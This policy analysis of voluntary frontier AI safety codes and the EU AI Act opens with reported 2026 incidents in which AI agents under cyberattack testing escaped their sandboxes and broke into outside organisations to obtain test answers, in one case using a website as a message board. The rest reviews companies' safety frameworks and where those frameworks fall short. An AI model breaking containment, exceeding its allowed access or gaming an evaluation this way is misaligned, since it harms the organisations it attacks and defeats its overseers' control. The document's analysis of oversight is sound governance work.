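The model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, an internal research prototype "not intended for release", was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

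The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that the incidents went back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

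More cases emerged in September, when independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google also disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* mentions similar cases at Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot.

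### What the codes required beforehand

All three codes call for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the agents escaped during such tests. The researchers had good reason to remove the safeguards, because testing a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about what it could do. The EU code asks companies to give evaluators a version with few safeguards. A developer that follows the codes therefore takes on a new risk that the model will escape, and needs a test environment strong enough to contain it.

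Action 1 of the Hiroshima code calls for secure test environments, but the G7 set no standard for how secure they should be. Action 6 covers protecting a model and its weights from intruders, but not stopping a model from getting into other people's computers.

The Seoul procedure uses tests to measure danger but does not account for the danger a test can itself create. Ministers at Seoul had counted models that evade human oversight among the severe risks, so a company could well have set a threshold for that risk. But OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so a promise not to deploy it would have changed nothing. The promise not to develop an intolerably risky model was more relevant, but it takes effect only once a company has judged the risk too high, and the companies agreed to assess models during training only "as appropriate".

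The EU code was stricter, because it requires signatories to assess the risks of both loss of control and cyber offence. However, its sandbox requirement is mainly meant to stop a model from copying its weights elsewhere, and a sandbox could do that while still letting an agent reach an outside organisation's server. The duty to assess risk applies more directly to the July attacks, because a company that planned to run an agent without safeguards should have considered what would happen if the agent got out.

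Anthropic's three cases involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates Anthropic's models. The codes encourage outside testing, but the Hiroshima and Seoul texts do not specify who must secure a test environment that the developer does not own.

### Noticing and stopping an attack

None of the three codes set a time limit for noticing that an agent had escaped. Action 2 of the Hiroshima code covers monitoring after release, so it doesn't clearly apply to an internal prototype. The EU code's monitoring provisions also focus on models already in use. Anthropic found its earliest case about three months after it happened, and only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

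The duty to stop is no more precise, because under both the EU code and the Seoul commitments it depends on the company's own judgement of the risk after the event. One test that went wrong doesn't prove that the model is beyond control, since the fault may lie in the test environment. But an agent that attacks an outside organisation to pass a test also reveals something about its propensities, and a better sandbox would not change those.

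### Whom the companies told

OpenAI and Anthropic each informed the European Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to an official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification.

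OpenAI may well have met the EU code's reporting deadline, which for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days after the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If OpenAI first learned of the breach from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, it had until 21 July, the day it made its own public statement. If its staff knew earlier, the deadline was earlier. Anthropic could be on time even for an attack in April if it reported within five days of finding the evidence.

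OpenAI's record on its other incidents is weaker. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson who said that OpenAI sent the AI Office no formal report on RubyGems, although the office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. The company said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. RubyGems had suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files.

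The AI Act gives some support to a narrow reading. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It lacks the code's separate category of serious cybersecurity breaches, so a break-in that causes no harm or damage may not count. Of the two, only the Act is binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A cautious company could also report doubtful cases. The Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

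The companies also shared information with people outside government, as Action 4 of the Hiroshima code encourages. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and had two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Anthropic gave METR access for at least eight weeks to its test transcripts and to employees, whom it allowed to share confidential information. It also urged other developers to review their own tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had taken only nine days to find and publish three incidents it had previously missed, which showed how useful such sharing can be.

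### Does the law cover a model in testing?

The AI Office's inquiry depends on what the AI Act means by the market. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service, that the Act's rules apply to general-purpose models that companies place on the EU market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research or prototyping before that stage. OpenAI's prototype was never going to reach the market, so on a plain reading the duties to assess risks and report incidents did not apply to it.

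Four members of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on it, read it in much the same way. They say that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and regard this as a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

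An argument for the opposing view is that the duty to notify the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold can arise long before release, which would be odd if the Act did not cover unreleased models. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The code likewise covers both development and release, and includes tests during training.

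Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's live systems is certainly operating in those conditions. But the Act describes such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a simulated environment. That seems to refer to a trial a company chooses to run, and OpenAI had intended a simulation. Gori compares this with EU product liability law, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape.

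Whether each model had already been released also matters. In July Stan described GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's flagship, while Arnold and Llerena describe the attack as the work of systems not yet available to the public. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it much harder to invoke the exemption for work before release, even though the version under test had fewer safeguards than the one on sale. The Commission might then have a good case over Sol but a poor one over the other model, although both took part in the same attack.

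Arnold and Llerena, who write mainly about American law, give a practical reason for laws to cover models that developers use internally. Developers are usually the first to use their most capable systems, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, so a law that applies only from release doesn't cover the period when outsiders know least. They also warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments uncover, it has a reason to do fewer of them, unless the law sets a minimum.

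### What the Commission has said and done

Commission officials have described their position inconsistently. The New Indian Express reports that Regnier said the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that another official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

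This difference affects which of a company's failures the law covers. If the law applies only from the moment of escape, it covers the company's response, such as containing the damage and reporting it, but not the weak test environment or a poor risk assessment beforehand, the failures a regulator would most want to prevent. The lifecycle view would cover those too. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and a case on those grounds would need the lifecycle view.

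OpenAI and Anthropic signed a code that covers development, so it would be awkward for them to argue that their promises began only at release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act, so their signatures do not settle whether the Act applies before release. The timing could cause another dispute, because the attacks took place after the duties began in August 2025 but before the Commission could enforce them.

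Euronews made the inquiry public on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information. The AI Office's wider questions to developers include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

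Officials asked both companies whether the attacks had affected organisations based in the EU, Bloomberg reports. The answers could decide whether the attacks affected the EU market, since Hugging Face is an American company with many European users. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings but said these could slip to January.

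Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, its strongest remedy, ordering a company to withdraw a model from the European market, would do little here because OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype there. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen said in October that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but that advice would not have protected Hugging Face. A more useful remedy might be to restrict models' internet access until companies fix their safety problems, which Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares regulators could consider.

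### Would the Paris Call have changed anything?

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call on 9 November, and several of its provisions seem to respond to the summer's events. Developers promised to have emergency means of shutting down any model within their control, including models in training or internal use. This removes the doubt about whether unreleased models are covered, at least for that promise. The promise would probably have made little difference in July, because both companies could presumably already stop their own tests. Anthropic's problem was that it did not know for months that its tests needed stopping.

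The declaration's passage on early warning could have helped more. If OpenAI had discovered and shared the RubyGems incident in May, Anthropic might have reviewed its tests two months sooner, and OpenAI would have had reason to strengthen its test environment before the attack on Hugging Face. But the declaration does not oblige anyone to send such a warning. The EU code already had firmer reporting duties, yet OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems. An alert system among the signatories would also have left out three of the five developers whose agents escaped, because Google, Meta and Moonshot did not sign.

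## Have developers kept their promises?

The attacks of 2026 tested the codes in a few cases, and several studies have examined developers' wider record. The studies find that leading developers usually publish the documents they promised, but that the documents rarely contain thresholds an outsider could check or firm provisions for outside review. Since 2025, at least four leading companies have also weakened their promises to stop when a model becomes too dangerous.

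### Who has published a safety framework?

At Seoul, each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The other two had partly complied. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without explaining how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

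The count seems to have changed little since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), in a version revised in early 2026, lists the same six companies as having no published framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, reports that Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now called Z.ai) still had none, more than two years after they signed. The evidence for the other four dates from early 2026.

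None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Nor had Mistral, which is more surprising because it also signed the EU code and the Paris Call. The EU code requires companies with the most capable models to give the AI Office a framework, but doesn't always require them to publish it. Mistral may therefore have a confidential one, which would satisfy the EU code but not the Seoul promise.

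A company may publish a framework without following it. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had put most of its framework into practice, and the institute describes Meta's as mostly in practice too. It lists those of OpenAI, Google and xAI as still in progress.

### What the frameworks contain

In December 2025, METR compared which elements each of the twelve frameworks contains. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, and all except Naver's cover protecting model weights. They differ more on the central Seoul promises, which are about thresholds and stopping. The last column of this table shows the overall score that Stelling and colleagues gave each framework.

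| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
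| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Therefore, only six of the twenty signatories had published a framework with all three elements. Even this count is generous, because any passage on an element, however vague, earned a "yes".

Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons. The exception, Cohere's, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are mostly present harms. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere excluded nuclear risks and self-replication because it considered the research on them immature. That view of the research is defensible, but it is an odd reason to leave them out of a document meant to address severe risks.

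### Scores for the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at or with SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They judged each framework against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it fully meets, and a commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may". Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

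The study rates how much a framework promises and how precisely, not whether the company kept those promises. The median score was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion from its rivals would score 51%, so many of the gaps come from choices that individual companies made.

Thresholds were among the weakest areas. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mostly because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI was more precise about models that speed up AI research. One of its thresholds is reached when an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

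Some companies also put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. xAI's figure is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But no company said what probability of such harm it would accept, so a reader can't tell whether xAI would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an attack or only one in a million.

Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI shared the highest score on the promise to stop, 50%. OpenAI would halt development at its highest threshold but does not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could continue if a rival's model were equally dangerous. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

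G42 made the strongest promise of outside review, committing to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write that framework, which is a reason to treat the company's third place with some caution. Anthropic promised a roughly annual review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its safeguards were good enough. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

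The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, looks at companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. Its 2026 index assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 |
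|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The overall grades depend partly on matters outside the codes, such as military work, whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. The grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are therefore better evidence of whether companies have kept their promises about catastrophic risk.

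According to the 2026 index, none of the companies had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Such a trial would be the most direct way to find out whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon. Almost no company had a fully independent review of its safety tests, and Google and OpenAI paid their outside testers, which could weaken the testers' independence.

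OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders had finished testing a model only after "some period of broad internal use". The timing of such tests matters more since the 2026 attacks, some of which involved unreleased models.

Companies' internal decision-making is another weak point. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies' practices fell below the EU code's standard. It cited a lack of independent oversight and measurable thresholds, both of which the code requires in some form.

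### The White House commitments

The nearest thing to a compliance score for the Hiroshima code covers an older set of promises, the commitments that companies first made to the White House in July 2023. The G7 took much of the code's text from those commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that eventually signed them.

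The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting a phrase from the original text. One indicator, for example, was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. The researchers did not count news reports or leaks.

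The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple signed a year after the first group and had only about five months to act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took the top six places, each with at least 60%, and all were among the first seven signatories.

The sixteen companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. Eleven scored zero, including Cohere, IBM, Meta and Nvidia.

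A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a sensible company won't publish the details of its security. Some of the eleven also do little model training of their own and have few weights to protect. But most did not even confirm that they have an insider threat programme, though doing so would not help a thief.

Plans for stronger security were also thin. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical essay, points out that Google planned only as far as the fourth of five security levels, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI intended to write a higher standard later, and xAI had published nothing about future security. The essay's prediction that companies will abandon costly plans is speculative, although it notes that their policies allow this.

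### What companies report

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* summarises the first 19 reports that organisations submitted under the Hiroshima code, between February and April 2025. All the organisations described several layers of protection, such as training models to behave safely and monitoring them in use. Some relied on outside audits or expert panels. Companies that sell to the public often published details of their models' risks, while those that sell to businesses tended to share them privately with clients.

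The summary gives no figures for how many organisations test for CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities or loss of control. Larger companies concentrated on "systemic risks", but the OECD's examples of these are societal bias and large-scale misuse. The OECD's later analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations and is also arranged by broad themes, such as governance and transparency.

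According to the early findings, secure test environments were also standard among the participants. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in the first round (OECD, 2025), and about a year later agents at both companies escaped from their test environments. The companies may well have answered honestly, because a questionnaire can establish that a test environment exists but not whether it will contain a more capable model a year later.

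The Hiroshima code also asks developers to share information about dangers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to tell one another about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not reveal which companies had done so or what they had shared. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the information was a serious warning or a routine update.

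Anthropic has a written procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. OpenAI told the institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, although the EU code it had signed sets deadlines for doing so. The lack of a written rule may help explain why OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident.

### Promises that changed after signing

In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. The previous version had committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, according to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic would only consider a pause, and the decision would depend partly on its competitors.

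Anthropic explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues praise it for doing so. The previous policy had already moved in this direction with a marginal-risk clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had an equally dangerous model without similar protections. The case for a conditional pause is much the same, because a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals and the danger remains.

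The institute's reviewers were not persuaded. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to reverse it. Their main objection is that if each company holds back only when its rivals do, none has to go first. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that others could verify.

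It is debatable whether Anthropic has broken its Seoul promise. The company published its changes and its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. But the text also commits it not to develop or deploy a model whose risk is intolerable, with no exception for what competitors do. A policy of considering a pause falls short of that commitment. Anthropic would clearly break the promise only if it went ahead with such a model, and nobody has shown that it has.

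The reviewers found that, like Anthropic, other developers had weakened their commitments. OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta had backed away from its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

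Google's September 2025 revision shows how small changes in wording can loosen a framework. An earlier threshold for automated AI research referred to doubling the pace of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The new one refers to "substantially accelerating" progress from "historical rates", which is much harder to test. The earlier version also named three internal councils that oversaw the framework, whereas the new one mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Google's internal practice may have stayed the same, but outsiders now have fewer specific commitments to check it against.

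The clearest gap between promise and conduct is at xAI. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds and committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. It released the model without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and test results), despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The final framework, published in August, dropped those thresholds and the firm commitment to outside testing. Three weeks earlier, xAI had signed the EU code's safety chapter, which requires outside evaluators in most cases.

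### Did companies rewrite their frameworks for the EU code?

Some frameworks became broader while their promises to stop became weaker. Google added manipulation and misalignment to its framework in the same revision that loosened its thresholds. By Stelling and colleagues' count, it became the only one of the twelve companies whose published framework covered all four of the EU code's compulsory risks. Google had signed the code the month before, so the code probably had some influence.

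The other leading companies had not followed by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the code's four risks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks dated from the spring of 2025, before the final code appeared, and neither company tracked manipulation as a main category. Meta rejected the code, but its newer framework includes provisions on loss of control and a commitment to publish a description of how its models should behave. Companies evidently have reasons besides signing the code to cover more risks.

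In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its main policy, covering its reporting duties under the EU AI Act and a California law. Stelling and colleagues continued to score the main policy because it was more comprehensive. If other companies also write separate documents for regulators, their best-known frameworks may become a poorer guide to what they have to do.

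Smaller developers can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) as a template. It sets out what a hypothetical company might write, drawing mainly on the EU code's safety chapter. It could save a company weeks of drafting, but the company would still have to choose its own thresholds and pay for the tests.

### How far to trust the ratings

All these ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute assumes that official reports are truthful because it can't verify them. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. They also check whether a framework contains a process without judging how good it is, so a company could set a precise threshold far too high and still score well. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026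 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the index does not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

Some rankings depend on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google because Meta wrote more explicitly about threats and monitoring. The Future of Life Institute puts Google well ahead, partly because it also considers research and testing. Both found vague thresholds and little independent review. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute assessed the frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

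Showing that a code caused a company's behaviour is even harder. The best evidence comes from the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. Three companies had published one before the summit and nine more did so afterwards, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, have published none. The commitments probably persuaded at least some of the nine to publish policies they would otherwise have kept private or never written. But eight signatories did not publish a full framework, so signing was not enough to ensure publication.

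The later revisions have several possible causes. Companies were honouring voluntary promises, but they were also preparing for binding rules in the EU and California, and their models were becoming more dangerous. The Hiroshima reports offer a little direct evidence, because participants told the OECD that reporting had helped them coordinate internally and clarify who was responsible for AI risks. The *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, presents this as a sign that the process is valuable. These benefits are modest, and the organisations had volunteered to take part.

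The White House study has the same problem. It has no measurements from before July 2023, so OpenAI's 83% may include practices that the company would have adopted anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done to meet it and what they changed. Someone would still have to check the report, but it would show which practices a company claims to have started because it signed.

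## How do the codes compare with treaties, UN processes and national laws?

Governments have also dealt with the dangers of advanced AI through a human rights treaty, UN bodies, testing institutes, bilateral talks, and state laws. None of these measures, and none of the four codes, combines binding duties for developers, a precise definition of catastrophe, independent checks, and membership that includes both the United States and China.

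| Instrument | Whom it binds | Gravest risks | Legal force | Who verifies | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, Seoul and Paris codes | Nobody legally; developers and, at Paris, governments make promises | No definition | None | Nobody | Varies; only Seoul has Chinese companies |
| EU code | Signatories, through the AI Act | "Systemic risk", with four compulsory risks | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | The AI Office | 21 companies, plus xAI for the safety chapter |
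| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Nobody | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | Nobody | 28 countries and the EU |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify it | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding, but not yet in force | States report to one another | 21 signatories, one ratification |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2026) | Nobody | "Catastrophic outcomes", without a definition | None | Nobody; the panel reviews evidence | All 193 UN members |
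| Network of state AI institutes (2024) | Nobody | No common definition | None | Institutes test models if developers agree | Nine countries and the EU at the start |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Member states | No known definition | Agreement between states | No known checks | 29 countries |
| US–China talks (2026) | Nobody legally | No definition | Political understanding | Nobody | Two countries |
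| California's SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | State law | The state receives reports | About five to eight large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Nearly the same as California's | State law | A new state office receives reports | Developers of similar size |
| US access framework (2026) | Nobody | A classified process selects the models | Voluntary | Federal agencies get early access | Developers that take part |
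| Chinese AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Nobody legally | No numerical definition | None | No known outside checks | 17 Chinese companies |

The instruments with the broadest membership impose the fewest duties. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration and belong to the UN, but neither the declaration nor the UN imposes duties on developers. The binding rules for developers come from the EU and two American states. Only the two states have set a numerical threshold for catastrophe, and only the EU's AI Office can order a company to open a model for inspection.

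### Agreements between states

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI summit on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 issued the Hiroshima code. Its signatories recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. This wording is stronger than anything in the Hiroshima, Seoul or Paris texts, but the declaration asks much less of developers. It says they have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and leaves them to work out what that means.

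The Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. States that join must identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with those values. The convention does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. A pandemic would violate the right to life, but the treaty does not specify how much help with a pathogen an AI system may give.

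The convention's exemptions leave out some of the gravest dangers. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would therefore have raised much the same dispute under the convention as under the EU's AI Act. A lawyer could argue that the exception for harmful tests applied because an agent that broke into a company's systems threatened the privacy of the company's users.

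The treaty also lets states choose whether to apply its obligations to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and the EU attached its own declaration on private companies when it ratified. Only a state can breach the treaty, so a developer that ignored a dangerous test result would be subject to whatever rules its own government had put into national law.

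The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. An undated Council of Europe summary lists 21 signatories, "including all G7 members", and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The statement about G7 members seems to rely on the EU's signature, because the Dutch Treaty Database's list of parties to the convention has no separate entries for France, Germany or Italy.

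According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 March 2027, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 July, almost three years after it opened for signature. The Seoul companies, by comparison, had nine months to publish their safety frameworks.

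### The UN process

In 2025 the UN General Assembly separated the scientific work from the politics by creating a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss what to do about it. The experts serve in a personal capacity and come from every region, with members from the United States, China and Russia. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU code, is one of the panel's two chairs.

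In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its two main reasons are that AI could let novices cause harm in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The panel doesn't define "catastrophic" or estimate how likely such outcomes are.

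The panel is more specific about the weakness of voluntary codes. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, but the panel notes that they define those thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification". Developers also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". This conclusion applies fully to the Seoul commitments but less to the EU code, which gives the AI Office access to test results and usually requires outside evaluators.

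The panel has a mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so it did not recommend a common threshold or an inspectorate. Tanner and colleagues report that the chairs feared recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. Governments that disagree about regulation may accept the findings more easily without recommendations, but they still have to agree on a response.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN members, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The panel's report helps to explain why, citing a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.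 A government with no computing power and few specialists may reasonably want to build up both before it negotiates thresholds for models it cannot test.

Secretary-General António Guterres then called on states, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

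The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also argued that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. A framework with all these elements would go beyond any of the four codes. The Paris Call promises common testing methods but sets no date for them, and the governments at Seoul planned shared thresholds that never appeared.

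The timetable looks optimistic. The Global Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, halfway through the year that Guterres proposed, and has no mandate yet for a session after that. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to finish the work. The United States is also opposed. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

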